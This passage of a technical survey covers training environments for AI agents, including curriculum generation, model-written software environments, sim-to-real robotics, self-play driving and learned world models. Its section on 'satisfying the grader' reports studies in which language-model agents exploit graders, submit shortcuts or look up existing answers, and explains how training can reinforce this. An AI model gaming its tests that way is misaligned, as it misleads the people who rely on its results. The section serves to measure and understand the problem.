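where θ stands for the settings of the environment, such as the positions of the walls, and U_θ is the reward that an agent earns in it. In practice, the program has both agents make several attempts, then subtracts the protagonist's average score from the antagonist's best. The builder and the antagonist learn to increase this number, while the protagonist learns to reduce it.

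Suppose that reaching the exit earns up to 1 point, with less for a slower route, and that the builder can choose among four mazes:

| Maze | Antagonist's score | Protagonist's score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Sealed exit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Short maze | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Long maze | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

A minimax builder would choose the sealed exit, where the protagonist scores least. Regret is zero there because both agents fail, and zero in the empty room because both succeed, so the PAIRED builder chooses a maze. It chooses the short maze over the long one because the antagonist can finish it faster, so the protagonist usually gets the easiest task it can't yet do. Once the protagonist has learned the short maze, regret there falls and the long maze becomes the better choice.

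The researchers tested the trained agents on mazes that people had designed. PAIRED agents succeeded in 40% of attempts at one difficult maze and 18% at another. The rates for minimax agents were 10% and 0%, and agents trained on random layouts solved neither maze. These success rates are low, but the builder had been given no specification of a maze.

True regret compares the protagonist with the best possible policy, but the formula uses the antagonist as a substitute for that policy. If a maze has a solution that neither agent can find, the measured regret is therefore zero, and the builder earns no reward for choosing it. The protagonist's worst-case regret is guaranteed to be as small as possible only if training reaches an equilibrium, and the weaknesses in Go programs show that it may not.

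### XLand and AdA

DeepMind tried these ideas on a much larger scale in XLand, which generates three-dimensional worlds and games. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes how XLand varied the terrain, objects, other players and each player's goal. A goal combined simple relations, such as "hold a purple sphere" or "be near a yellow cube". A program adjusted the training tasks to suit each agent's performance. When the researchers turned this adjustment off, a measure of the agents' performance on their weaker tasks fell by about 65%.

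The final agent scored at least some reward on every held-out task that a person could solve. This is a low standard, but an agent that had only memorised its training tasks would not have met it. The agent could also play capture the flag, which it had never trained on.

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) added rules about how objects react with one another. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might become a purple cube when they touch. Some rules were hidden, so the new agent, AdA, had to experiment. It got several attempts at each task and could remember the earlier ones, but its network did not change between attempts.

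AdA trained on tasks from a pool of 25 billion. Training on tasks with high estimated regret worked much better than training on randomly chosen ones. On 1,000 held-out tasks from the same generator, extra attempts improved AdA's score in more than 80% of cases. AdA also did better than agents of the same size trained on a pool of 200 million tasks. On 30 hand-written tasks, it improved about as quickly as human players, although the players complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores.

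People could solve some tasks that AdA could not, including one that required using one object as a tool to move another. Such situations were extremely rare in XLand, so AdA had hardly any practice at them. *Kinetix* (2024) also aims to train general agents, using open-ended physics-based control tasks.

### Practice environments for language-model agents

By 2026, much of this work had moved to agents built on language models, which carry out tasks by writing code and using software.

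Researchers can turn the history of open-source projects into programming exercises. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes the usual method. A program finds a reported bug that developers later fixed, and restores the project to its state before the fix. The agent receives the bug report and tries to repair the code. Its reward depends on hidden tests that fail on the old code and pass on the developers' version.

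Gui chose exercises by how much the reward varied between attempts. If an agent passes with probability p, the variance of a pass-or-fail reward is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time but only about 0.01 when it succeeds 1% or 99% of the time. Tasks with high variance are therefore at the edge of the agent's ability.

For everyday software, researchers generate the applications as well. Some have a language model imitate an application by making up its responses. *EnvScaler* (2026) warns that these responses can be false or inconsistent, and that the model may lose track of what has already happened. Others have the model write a working program with a real database, which *EnvFactory* (2026) describes as a practical compromise between realism, scale and stable training. *Agent World Model* (2026) reports generating 1,000 environments this way. Agents trained only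 on these environments by reinforcement learning did well on three outside benchmarks.

In the most detailed study, *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, Szot, Abnar and colleagues at Apple (2026) used a language model to write 64 apps in eight categories, including shopping, finance, messaging and productivity. For each app, the model listed what a user could do, designed a database and wrote the functions that read or change it. For each task, it wrote an instruction such as "buy a red mug", a checker, the starting data and a program that solves the task. The system kept a task only if the checker rejected the starting state and accepted the state after the solution had run. This removes impossible tasks and many broken checkers. But because one model writes all the parts, the checker and the solution may share the same misreading of an instruction,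 and the task would still pass the filter.

The system produced 458,752 tasks. A strong model attempted them, the checkers picked out its successful attempts, and the researchers trained smaller models to imitate these. They trained 849 models on different mixtures of data. Using only eight apps worked best with up to 512 tasks, but using all 64 was clearly best with 4,096 or more. As in Procgen, more practice in the same few environments eventually stopped helping.

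The table shows success rates before and after training on the full set, for models with 9 billion and 27 billion parameters.

| Test | 9 billion: before | After | 27 billion: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New apps from the same generator | 1.5% | 64.0% | 20.0% | 69.8% |
| AppWorld (harder tasks) | 26.4% | 77.0% | 61.5% | 81.5% |
| BFCL (tasks with several turns) | 39.3% | 53.6% | 54.4% | 65.0% |
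| ASTRA-Bench (hardest tasks) | 71.8% | 76.8% | 80.2% | 82.3% |

The last three tests use apps and tasks that the generator did not write, so the training carried over to unfamiliar apps. However, Szot and colleagues used the first two tests to choose the data mixture, and the improvements on the other two were much smaller. The models also learned by imitating a stronger model rather than by trial and error, so the results don't show how much they would have learned from the checkers' verdicts alone.

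More data does not always help. When Szot and colleagues trained models on Nemotron-Agentic, an earlier collection of about 335,000 simulated interactions, the models did worse than before in five of eight comparisons. The researchers attribute the decline to the collection's short, simple tasks.

All of these benchmarks involve calling functions in apps. The Apple environments have no user who can answer questions and lack the long email chains and documents of an ordinary office, so Yang's warning about unrepresentative practice still applies.

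### Satisfying the grader without doing the task

An agent can sometimes get a good score without doing what the designer wanted, which researchers call *reward hacking*. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) points out that tests check whether code passes, but not whether the agent produced it properly. An agent may therefore pass by taking a shortcut around the work, or by writing the kind of poor repair that maintainers rejected in METR's study.

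Several groups have measured how often this happens:

- *SWE-Marathon* (2026) examined 1,300 attempts at very long programming tasks. Agents tried some kind of exploit in 13.8% of them and submitted one in 10.2%. The grader, which had several layers of protection, rejected all 132 submitted exploits. The audit could count only the exploits it recognised, though, and a simpler grader might have accepted many of them.
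- *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found rates from 0% for two Claude models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.
- *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had models play a series of text games with an exploitable flaw. Two of the five models never used it in this test. The others often took several games to find it, but a model that had used it once almost always did so again.
- Gui found that nearly every model tested sometimes looked for an existing answer to a hard problem instead of working one out, and suspects that the models picked up the habit in training environments that leaked answers.

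*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against combining such figures into one overall rate, because the tasks, opportunities to cheat and definitions of cheating differ. Comparing related models on the same test is more informative. DeepSeek-V3 exploited the grader in 0.6% of cases, compared with 13.9% for R1-Zero, a version with additional reinforcement learning. This suggests that the extra training encouraged the behaviour, but the comparison covers only one family of models.

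Training could teach an agent to fool its grader. Suppose an agent solves a hard task honestly in 2% of attempts and fools the grader in 10%. Five of every six rewarded attempts are then exploits, and training makes all of them more likely. An automatic curriculum can make the problem worse. If a task is impossible but the agent fools its grader 30% of the time, the reward varies a lot between attempts, so a program that looks for high variance will rate it highly as a training task.

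### The human work behind the environments

Methods described as automatic can still require a lot of human work. Park (2025) calls this work *environment shaping* in *Towards Scalable Robot Learning without Physical Robots*. It includes deciding what the agent observes, what its actions mean, when an attempt ends and which intermediate steps earn a reward. Park argues that this takes researchers far more effort than tuning the learning algorithm.

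To show how much these choices matter, Park removed them one at a time from standard simulated robot tasks. A robot hand's score fell from 38,777 to 0 when it was rewarded only for the final result, and a humanoid's fell from 7,554 to 0 when it received the simulator's raw data instead of a selection prepared by engineers. A few removals made little difference or even helped, so some choices were unnecessary. Attempts to automate this work have mostly dealt with rewards. Park found that changing several choices together is harder, because improving them one at a time often gets stuck.

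Software environments need human work too. Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil (2025), in *Sweatshop data is over*, argue that good environments are now the main bottleneck in AI progress, and that building them will take experts working full-time for months. An environment that trains a model to do infrastructure engineering, for example, would have to test whether a system stays secure and keeps running when parts of it fail, which simple tests do not cover. Their company, Mechanize, builds such environments, so it has a commercial interest in this view. Apple's 64 model-written apps suggest that experts need not write everything, though people still chose the eight categories, the form of the tasks and the rules for rejecting bad ones.

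### Does variety produce general competence?

In experiments so far, agents that train on varied tasks get much better at new tasks from the same generator, and often somewhat better at similar tasks from elsewhere. None of these experiments shows that enough variety makes an agent competent at everything.

A generator can vary only what its author made variable. POET can widen the gaps in its obstacle courses, for example, but it cannot add a locked door. The version of XLand used to train AdA had more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks, but so few required tools that AdA failed on a task that needed one. Better task selection does not remove this limit, because even PAIRED's builder can adjust only the settings its designer left open. A generator of business negotiations might vary prices, deadlines and the other side's patience, but agents would never practise a negotiation in which a regulator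 steps in unless the author had included regulators.

Language models can now write the generators, and their training data includes text about regulators. Apple's researchers did not have to list every feature of every app, because the model generated between 31 and 143 functions for each, far more than the five features that POET could vary. This advance makes the objection much weaker for software.

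Generated environments are less convincing when they simulate something other than software. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed work on both programmed environments and those generated by a neural network, sometimes as video. It found well-established ways to check whether an environment works correctly, but much less research on whether environments are varied, complex or realistic enough. Working correctly is most of what matters for a simulated shopping app, because a real app is also just code and a database. But a simulated regulator can run without errors and still behave nothing like a real one, and an agent that practises against it will learn to deal with a language model's guess at how regulators behave.

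## Hand-built simulators and the gap to reality

Machines are easier to simulate than regulators because engineers know the physical laws that govern machines. A simulated robot can practise thousands of times faster than a real one, and it can fall over without breaking anything. But a policy that does well in a simulator often does worse on the real machine. Roboticists call this loss the *sim-to-real gap* and have developed several ways to shrink it.

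### What a physics simulator computes

A physics simulator stores the position and velocity of every moving part and advances them in small steps, often of a few thousandths of a second. At each step, it:

1. converts the policy's latest command into forces at the motors;
2. finds which bodies are touching;
3. calculates the contact forces that keep those bodies from passing through each other, including friction, which cannot exceed a fixed multiple μ of the force pressing the surfaces together;
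4. works out the accelerations, then updates the velocities and positions;
5. generates the readings that the robot's sensors would give.

In symbols, the fourth step is

v′ = v + Δt · M⁻¹(τ + f − c),  q′ = q + Δt · v′,

where q stands for the positions, v for the velocities and Δt for the length of the step. M describes the masses and how they are distributed, τ is the motor forces, f is the contact forces, and c accounts for gravity and the effects of the parts' own motion.

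Contact causes much of the gap between simulation and reality. Real surfaces deform slightly when they meet, and their friction changes with dust, wear and moisture. Most simulators treat the bodies as rigid and use a single friction coefficient, μ, for each pair of materials. A block sliding at 1 metre per second stops after about 10 cm if μ is 0.5, but after 17 cm if μ is 0.3, so a modest error in μ can put an object out of a gripper's reach. Cables, cloth and foam are even harder to simulate, because their shapes keep changing and take many more numbers to describe.

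Sensors and motors also add errors. Simulated camera images are usually too clean, and real commands take time to have an effect. If a robot's hand moves at 1 metre per second and the delay is 50 milliseconds, the hand travels 5 cm before it responds. When other people are involved, as in driving, the simulator also needs a model of their behaviour, which can't be derived from the laws of mechanics.

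### Wrong numbers and missing effects

Some of these errors are wrong values for things the simulator represents, and others come from effects it leaves out. Levy, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation Distillation*, tested a four-legged robot on an example of each. In one test, the robot had slippery plastic wrapped around its feet and had to cross sloping panels covered in Teflon. The simulator already had a setting for friction, so the problem was an unusual value. In the other, the robot walked over two thick pads of memory foam, and the simulator could not represent ground that gives way.

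A policy can also learn physically impossible behaviour when the simulator leaves something out. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained simulated cars that at first took sharp bends at speeds no real car could manage, because the simulator did not limit tyre grip. The researchers added a limit, and could then measure or vary grip.

### Measuring the parameters

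The most direct remedy for a wrong number is to measure it. In *system identification*, engineers record how the real machine moves, then look for the settings θ that make the simulator's predictions match:

minimise over θ: Σ ‖s_{t+1} − f_θ(s_t, a_t)‖²,

where s_t is the recorded state at time t, a_t is the action, and f_θ is the simulator's prediction of the next state.

Yao, Chang and Chen (2026) point out in *World Translation* that this only calibrates a model whose form somebody has already chosen, so it can't account for dynamics outside that model. For example, the best fit to data from the foam pads might be a robot with weak motors. That could reproduce the recordings quite well and still give bad predictions on a hard floor.

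### Training across a range

Domain randomisation can vary the physics as well as the layout of a maze, with a range for each uncertain setting, such as friction. Training then looks for the policy π with the highest average score J over the whole range P:

maximise over π: E_{θ∼P}[J(π, θ)].

The roboticist Eric Jang (2021) describes the hope that the policy can treat the real world as one more instance of what it trained on. This works only if the real machine behaves like one of the simulated machines in the range and the policy does well on that machine. A high average across the range does not guarantee good performance on any one machine. If the simulator omits an effect, widening the other ranges may or may not make up for it.

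Even a little variation in a simulator can determine whether a policy works outside it. Sisask and colleagues multiplied every steering and acceleration command by a hidden factor between 0.9 and 1.1, which differed from car to car. Policies trained without these factors made no meaningful progress in CARLA, a more detailed driving simulator, because they steered too much or too little.

Training across a wide range of conditions makes a policy cautious. Suppose a car travelling at 10 metres per second has to stop at a line, and the policy cannot tell how slippery the road is. The car needs about 5 metres to stop if the friction coefficient μ is 1.0, and 17 metres if it is 0.3. A policy trained on everything in between has to start braking 17 metres away, even on a dry road. Yao and colleagues describe this as trading optimal performance for robustness. A policy with a memory can avoid some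 of this loss by using the car's recent movements to work out how slippery the road is.

OpenAI's robot hand was the best-known early success. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), OpenAI trained a policy in simulation to turn the faces of the cube, while a conventional algorithm chose which faces to turn. The training program varied the simulator's physical settings within set ranges and widened those ranges whenever the policy did well at their edges, so training got harder as the policy improved. The network also had a memory, which let it adjust to the particular hand it was controlling. After the equivalent of about 13,000 years of practice, the real hand solved 60% of scrambles that needed 15 turns, but only 20% of the hardest ones, which needed 26.

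### Learning a correction from real data

Another approach keeps the simulator and learns its errors. Engineers run the real machine, record the difference between what the simulator predicted and what happened, and train a model r to predict that difference:

s_{t+1} ≈ f_θ(s_t, a_t) + r(s_t, a_t).

The policy then trains in the corrected simulator. Because r comes from data, it can include effects that nobody wrote an equation for.

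In 2019, a team at ETH Zurich used a related idea for ANYmal, a four-legged robot whose motors were hard to model. They trained a small network on recordings of the real motors and put it inside the simulator. Kaufmann and colleagues, in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023), recorded a few short flights of a real racing drone and used them to correct the simulated aerodynamics and the drone's estimates of its position. Their system, Swift, then won 15 of 25 races against three champion human pilots. All the races were on one track that Swift had trained for, and unlike the pilots, it could not recover from a crash.

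Learned corrections have trouble with events that give no warning. A walking robot without cameras can't tell whether its next step will land on a block or beside it. If half of such steps in the data land on the block, a correction trained to minimise its average error will predict an outcome in between, which never happens. Yao and colleagues try to solve this with the simulator's own record of what happened, which includes the block's position. They extract the hidden cause from a simulated movement and translate it into its real-world equivalent. For a humanoid on uneven blocks, this reduced the prediction error to 0.035, compared with 0.119 for a model given only the current sensor readings and command. That test used a second simulator with different physics in place of reality, but a four-legged robot also did better in a real trial. The method can't supply an effect that is entirely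 missing from the original simulator, such as a load that only the real robot carries.

### Adapting on the real robot

Levy and colleagues let the robot keep learning after it leaves the simulator. In simulation, they first train one network to predict the result of each possible action, and others to estimate how promising that result is. On the real robot, they update only the prediction network. The other networks can stay fixed because they only have to rank situations correctly, and a peg close to its hole is better than one far away, whatever the friction.

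With 15 to 30 minutes of real data, the robot improved at inserting pegs, screwing on table legs, and crossing both the slippery panels and the foam. It typically scored about twice as high as the best competing method. On the Teflon, the original network predicted a firm foothold, but the updated one correctly predicted a slip.

The simulated practice had to include many mistakes. When Levy and colleagues trained only on expert behaviour, success at peg insertion fell from 90% to 10% in simulated tests, because the training data didn't include the results of bad actions. They also warn that keeping the judgements fixed may limit how good the robot can get.

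### Rebuilding real scenes

Engineers can also copy a real workplace. *HyperSim* (2026), for example, places a reconstruction of the real background behind simulated objects, so the robot doesn't train in front of a blank backdrop.

The most ambitious results come from a company testing its own system. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes a system that records a real task, rebuilds it as a simulation and then varies the lighting, clutter, objects and physics. The company checks each copy by running the same sequence of actions in simulation and in reality and comparing the outcomes. It reports that policies trained only in these copies plugged in cables, moved test tubes and picked single pencils out of a pile, each for an hour without human help. The cable result is impressive because simulators have long handled cables badly, but an hour in one setting is weak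 evidence of how the robots would perform elsewhere.

World Labs also uses the copies to compare policies. On a task of passing a cube between two arms, it tested each version of a policy 2,000 times in simulation and 100 times on the real robot, and the two rankings agreed. This matters because real tests are slow. Jang had spent three years on a project that avoided simulation, and changed his mind largely because progress was hard to measure. The standard error of a success rate p after N trials is √(p(1 − p)/N). At a 50% success rate, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way after 100 trials, and still more than 1 point after 5,000. World Labs' 100 real trials can therefore confirm large differences between policies but not small ones.

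### Why walking came before grasping

Legged robots were the first to cross the gap between simulation and reality. In *Learning quadrupedal locomotion over challenging terrain* (2020), Lee and colleagues trained the ANYmal robot entirely in simulation and only on rigid ground, and it then walked through mud, snow, rubble and streams. No comparable result existed for robot arms handling everyday objects.

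The most likely reason is that walking requires less of a simulator. The main moving object is the robot itself, and its makers know its dimensions and weight. It can do much of its walking with only joint sensors and a motion sensor, which are much easier to simulate than a camera. A foot that lands a centimetre out of place usually still holds the robot up, and the next step can correct the error, whereas a peg that far out of place won't go into the hole.

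Manipulation also involves far more kinds of objects. Jang notes that anyone can buy a Rubik's cube and give it to a real robot, while building a simulated one that twists properly can take weeks. Training a home robot in simulation would require thousands of such models.

Levy and colleagues' simulated tests fit this explanation. Cutting the training data to a tenth lowered their four-legged robot's reward from 22.8 to 19.4 and the success rate at peg insertion from 90% to 6%. The two scales are not directly comparable, but the walking robot was clearly much less sensitive to the cut.

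### Robot arms and humanoids since 2025

Manipulation has since begun to catch up. *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a 2025 survey, credits many of the successes to the remedies above and to *co-training*, which mixes simulated and real data.

Researchers usually train these robots to imitate demonstrations. A person can give the demonstrations by remote control, or a planning program can generate them in simulation. Two studies allow a direct comparison of these sources. *Zero-HLM* (2026) tested a humanoid that had to walk to an object and handle it, and *InstructMove* (2026) tested a robot that had to reach for and lift objects named in an instruction. The table shows success on real robots, with the number of demonstrations in brackets. The *Zero-HLM* figures are per task.

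| Test | Real only | Same number, simulated | Largest training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Zero-HLM*: whole task | 46.7% (100) | 43.3% (100) | 66.7% (800 simulated) |
| *InstructMove*: reaching | 38% (200) | 52% (200) | 68% (2,000 simulated and 200 real) |
| *InstructMove*: lifting | 22% (200) | 22% (200) | 36% (2,000 simulated and 200 real) |

In these tests, a simulated demonstration was about as useful as a real one. Simulation gave better results because researchers could generate many more demonstrations and vary them more. When *Zero-HLM* changed the robot's starting point, the position of the table and the objects, the robot succeeded 69% of the time with simulated training and 23% with real training.

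Success rates are still low for many tasks. In *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors*, Wang, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) used about 800 simulated demonstrations for each of four tasks, such as opening a drawer or lifting a banana. Their robot arm succeeded in 14 of 40 real attempts. A different kind of policy trained on 50 real demonstrations per task succeeded in 10 of 40, but with so few attempts the difference could easily be due to chance.

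### Can simulation replace real data?

In the essay *Sporks of AGI*, Sergey Levine, a co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, argues that simulations, videos of people and other surrogates for real robot data help only where they overlap with reality and the model can't tell the two apart. As models improve, they get better at telling them apart, so the useful overlap shrinks. Designers can hide the differences from the model, but this also removes information it could have used on the real task. Levine concludes that surrogates can supplement real data but cannot replace it.

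In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Levine gave a more general reason. Experience that a system generates itself lets it rehearse and compare options, but adds no new information about the world. A hand-built simulator adds some, because a person has written physical laws into it. But Levine expects the best synthetic experience to come increasingly from learned models, which get their knowledge from real data. Patel asked why robots could not learn from simulators as pilots do. Levine answered that pilots use the simulator knowing they will have to fly a real aircraft, while a model just learns to fit whatever data it receives.

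*MolmoB0T* (2026) offers some of the best evidence on the other side. It tested several policies trained on simulated data, giving each 120 real attempts at picking up and placing objects, in four settings at two institutions. One did significantly better than π₀-DROID, which has the same architecture but was trained on a large collection of real demonstrations, so the difference in data is a plausible explanation. *SimVLA* (2026) reports a similar advantage for robots that move around as they work. Its policy completed 54.4% of the average task, more than a leading model that had received 50 real demonstrations of each task.

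These results count against a strong version of Levine's claim, at least for short tasks with ordinary objects. They are weaker evidence against the argument about information. Wang and colleagues started from a video model that had already learned much about how real scenes look and move, and they attribute part of their success to it. This is consistent with Levine's remark to Patel that a model well grounded in real data could make better use of simulation. *InstructMove* also got its best scores by adding real demonstrations to simulated ones.

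One reader of Levine's essay objected that the important question is how much real data a robot needs, since tennis players develop most of their skill in drills before facing real opponents. Another suggested that simulators might improve faster than models learn to detect the simulators' flaws. Nobody has settled either point. Physical Intelligence has a commercial interest in real data being valuable, and World Labs has a similar interest in simulation.

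### Driving among other drivers

A simulated road needs other drivers as well as physics, and self-play can supply them. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, built a simulator called Gigaflow in which a single policy controls every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian, up to 150 at a time. Each one gets rewards for reaching its destination and staying in lane, and penalties for collisions and breaking traffic rules. Gigaflow varies the size of these rewards, so some drivers are cautious and a few will drive against the traffic, and none of them can see the others' goals.

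The policy drove 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten days on eight graphics processors, for less than $8,000 in computing. Without any human driving data, it beat the best specialised systems on three benchmarks. On one, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. The researchers judged that it could have avoided only five, and blamed most of the rest on simulated cars that swerved into it or on scenarios that began mid-collision.

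In a long test inside Gigaflow, the policy averaged 3 million kilometres between incidents. American drivers average about 829,000 kilometres between crashes reported to the police, but the two figures measure different things. All the drivers in the test were copies of the same policy, with its settings adjusted to put safety first. Two of the benchmarks used recordings of real traffic, but Cusumano-Towner and colleagues did all their work in simulation. The policy also received the positions of nearby vehicles directly, whereas a real car has to work them out from its sensors.

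Sisask and colleagues tried to build a similar system for the Estonian city of Tartu, with a network about a tenth of the size and much less training. On one set of CARLA routes it scored about 30 out of 100, compared with 93 for Gigaflow. Many of the faults came from the rules used to judge the driving. Most of its red-light violations occurred because CARLA defines running a light differently from the training simulator. In the rest, the policy had learned to avoid the simulated stop line, which covered only its own lane, by driving round it on the wrong side of the road. The team plans to use a real car eventually, but has tested these policies only in simulation.

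In self-play, a driving policy may also develop habits that human drivers don't share, just as the Diplomacy agent DORA developed habits unlike those of human players. *SPACeR* (2025) describes this as one of the main obstacles to using self-play policies on real roads, and tries to remove it by rewarding behaviour that is likely under a model of human drivers.

At least one carmaker, Xiaomi, has gone further. Its technical report *DriveZero* (2026) describes a policy trained by trial and error in simulated traffic, and a second policy that learns from the first to drive using only cameras. On a benchmark built from recorded driving, the camera-based policy scored 95.3, slightly above the 94.8 scored by the human drivers in the recordings. Xiaomi says the configuration it uses for real-world deployment was trained partly by self-play, because cars that follow fixed rules do not react as real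 drivers do. Self-play made little difference to the benchmark scores, though. Xiaomi says this is because the benchmark's cars also follow fixed rules, so it does not reward dealing well with more natural traffic.

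## Learned world models

A world model is a neural network that learns from recordings to predict how an environment will behave, so its designers don't have to write equations for cloth or rules for other drivers, as they would for a hand-built simulator. But the recordings limit how good its predictions can be, and a policy that practises inside the model can learn to exploit its mistakes.

### From recordings to imagined practice

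The training data consist of single steps, each with a state s_t, an action a_t, a reward r_t and the next state s_{t+1}. Training looks for network parameters θ that make the recorded outcomes as probable as possible:

maximise over θ: Σ log p_θ(s_{t+1}, r_t | s_t, a_t).

Unlike system identification, this starts without any equations, so it needs far more data.

In an *imagined rollout*, the model replaces the environment. The rollout starts from a recorded state, and the model generates the next state and reward after each action the policy chooses.

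Richard Sutton proposed an early version, Dyna, in 1991. After each real step, Dyna updates both the policy and the model, then takes extra imagined steps from places it has already visited. In a maze example from Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, an agent needed about 25 attempts to find a near-optimal route without imagined steps, but only about three with 50 imagined steps for every real one. The maze was an easy case because trying a move once in a square was enough to learn exactly what it did there.

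DeepMind's MuZero (2019) applied a learned model to much harder games. It turns a position into a list of numbers and predicts how that list changes with each move. The list only has to yield good predictions of the reward, the eventual result and the best next moves, so it can leave out anything that doesn't affect play, even if the board can't be reconstructed from what remains. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi without using the rules to look ahead, and it did very well on Atari games. But it learned from millions of real games, in which the rules determined the winner.

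### Dreamer 4 and the Minecraft diamond

Dreamer 4, which Google DeepMind researchers Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) describe in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, learned to play the video game Minecraft without touching the game during training. Its data were 2,541 hours of recorded human play, including the players' mouse and keyboard actions. Training had three phases:

1. One network learned to compress each video frame into a short list of numbers. Another learned to predict the list for the next frame from the earlier frames and the player's actions.
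2. The researchers added outputs that predicted what the player would do next and whether the player had just completed a given task. This gave them a policy that imitated people and a learned reward.
3. The policy practised in imagined rollouts that began from recorded situations. The learned reward scored each rollout, and a value function estimated the reward that would follow after it ended. The world model stayed fixed, and a penalty kept the policy close to human play.

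The rewards therefore came from data, as the dynamics did. The recordings included a log of events, such as a player picking up an item, which the researchers used to label 20 tasks with a reward for completion.

The researchers then tested the agent in the real game for 1,000 one-hour episodes. It started each episode with no items, in a random world. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of episodes and an iron pickaxe in 29%, and it found a diamond in 0.7%. Imagined practice helped most with the hardest items. No earlier agent trained only on recordings had obtained a diamond. An agent that started from Google's Gemma 3 model and imitated the same recordings made an iron pickaxe in 11% of episodes.

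The diamond rate is based on about seven successes, so the true rate could plausibly be between 0.3% and 1.4%. Experienced players take about 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions, to find a diamond. The researchers also helped Dreamer 4 with planning by giving it a fixed sequence of intermediate tasks that led to the diamond. Its success is therefore stronger evidence that an agent can learn to carry out individual steps through imagined practice than that it can learn which steps to take.

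The model learned mostly by watching video. When Hafner and colleagues removed the record of actions from all but 100 hours of the video, the model still predicted the effects of actions with more than 80% of its full accuracy. It could also predict the effects of actions in two regions of the game that it had seen only in video without recorded actions. This matters because the internet has an enormous amount of video, and very little of it includes a record of actions.

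### Interactive video models

DeepMind's Genie (2024) was trained on videos of platform games, without any record of the players' actions. It learned a small set of codes that best accounted for the change from one frame to the next, and a person could then use these codes as controls. Genie 3 (August 2025) generates a three-dimensional world from a written description and lets a user move around it in real time for a few minutes.

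These models could give agents an almost unlimited supply of environments to practise in. In November 2025, DeepMind reported that its game-playing agent SIMA 2 had improved by practising in worlds generated by Genie 3. A language model set the tasks and scored the attempts, so the world dynamics, the tasks and the scores all came from neural networks.

But a world that looks convincing may still respond wrongly. Hafner and colleagues note that models like Genie 3 struggle with the exact physics of objects, and that Genie 3 offers only camera movements and a single general "interact" button. They had a person try 16 tasks inside each of several Minecraft models. The person completed 14 in Dreamer 4's model and five in Oasis, the next best, which tended to add large structures on its own after the player placed a few blocks. Dreamer 4's model keeps only the last 9.6 seconds in memory, and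 items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason.

By 2026, researchers were building similar models specifically for robots. In *PrimeSim*, Davies, Ma and colleagues (2026) further trained a general video generator on 30,110 hours of demonstrations from 22 kinds of robot. The model generates matching views from three cameras about ten times a second. They then used it to train a policy that had already learned from demonstrations. After 200 rounds of practice inside the model, the policy's success rate in LIBERO, a conventional physics simulator, rose from 61.7% to 73.2%. This is a useful gain, but the test did not involve a real robot.

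### How small errors accumulate

An imagined rollout uses each prediction as the starting point for the next, so an early mistake can spoil everything after it. Suppose that each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and that the model's prediction at any step is wrong with probability at most e. Imagine running the policy in the model and in reality with the same luck, so that the two rollouts stay identical until the first wrong prediction. The chance that they have separated by step t is at most te. In the worst case, every reward from then on is wrong by a full point. The expected error over H steps is then at most

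e + 2e + … + He = eH(H + 1)/2.

The highest possible return is H, so the share of it that the model misjudges is at most e(H + 1)/2, or about eH/2. If e is 0.001, that is about 0.5% for a rollout of 10 steps and 50% for one of 1,000. (If the errors are independent, some rollouts contain several and others none, and the second figure falls to about 37%.)

In Minecraft, 1,000 steps last only 50 seconds. Getting a diamond takes 24,000 actions, and to keep the bound to 10% over that many, a model could make at most about one error in 120,000 predictions.

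Results in practice are often better than this. Many errors have no effect on the reward, such as the wrong texture on a distant hill. A policy can also correct for errors. If the model puts a cup a centimetre too far to the left, a policy that watches the cup will reach a centimetre further and still grasp it. If someone only wants to know which of two policies is better, errors that affect both equally don't matter.

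It can also turn out worse, because researchers usually measure e on recordings of other policies. A new policy may do things the recordings rarely show, and the model is wrong more often in those cases. The frames it generates are also never perfect, so it soon has to continue from images unlike any it trained on. In *GigaWorld-1*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran several general-purpose video models for 40 seconds each. The models often began with plausible clips, but the viewpoint drifted and objects lost their identity.

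One remedy is to train the model on its own output. Davies and colleagues compared several versions on rollouts of 61 to 105 seconds. In a version trained to continue its own output only within short clips, the typical pixel error grew about eightfold from the start of a rollout to the end. It grew about twofold in a version trained to do so over whole episodes and given a memory that kept the opening scene and a sparse record of later frames.

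Training on generated frames, however, can teach the model to follow actions less closely. The training target is the recorded next frame, which shows what an action did to the real scene, and the generated scene may no longer match the real one. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reduced this problem by mixing in recorded frames and letting the model run only one small step on its own output at a time.

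### Why training finds a model's mistakes

A policy's score in a world model is its true score plus the model's error, so choosing the policy with the highest score favours policies whose scores are too high. Suppose 100 policies all succeed half the time in reality, and the model's estimates are off by random amounts with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The policy with the highest estimate will appear to succeed about 62% of the time, although it is no better than the rest. Reinforcement learning makes this worse, because it compares far more than 100 policies and keeps adjusting the policy in whatever direction raises the score.

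In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a learned model of a video game in which the player has to survive fireballs thrown by monsters. The agent found a way of moving that stopped the model's monsters from ever forming a fireball. In a version of the model with very little randomness, it survived for an average of 2,086 steps out of a possible 2,100. In the real game it averaged 193, slightly less than an agent that moved at random. Adding randomness to the model made the trick unreliable, and the agent's average in the real game rose to 1,092.

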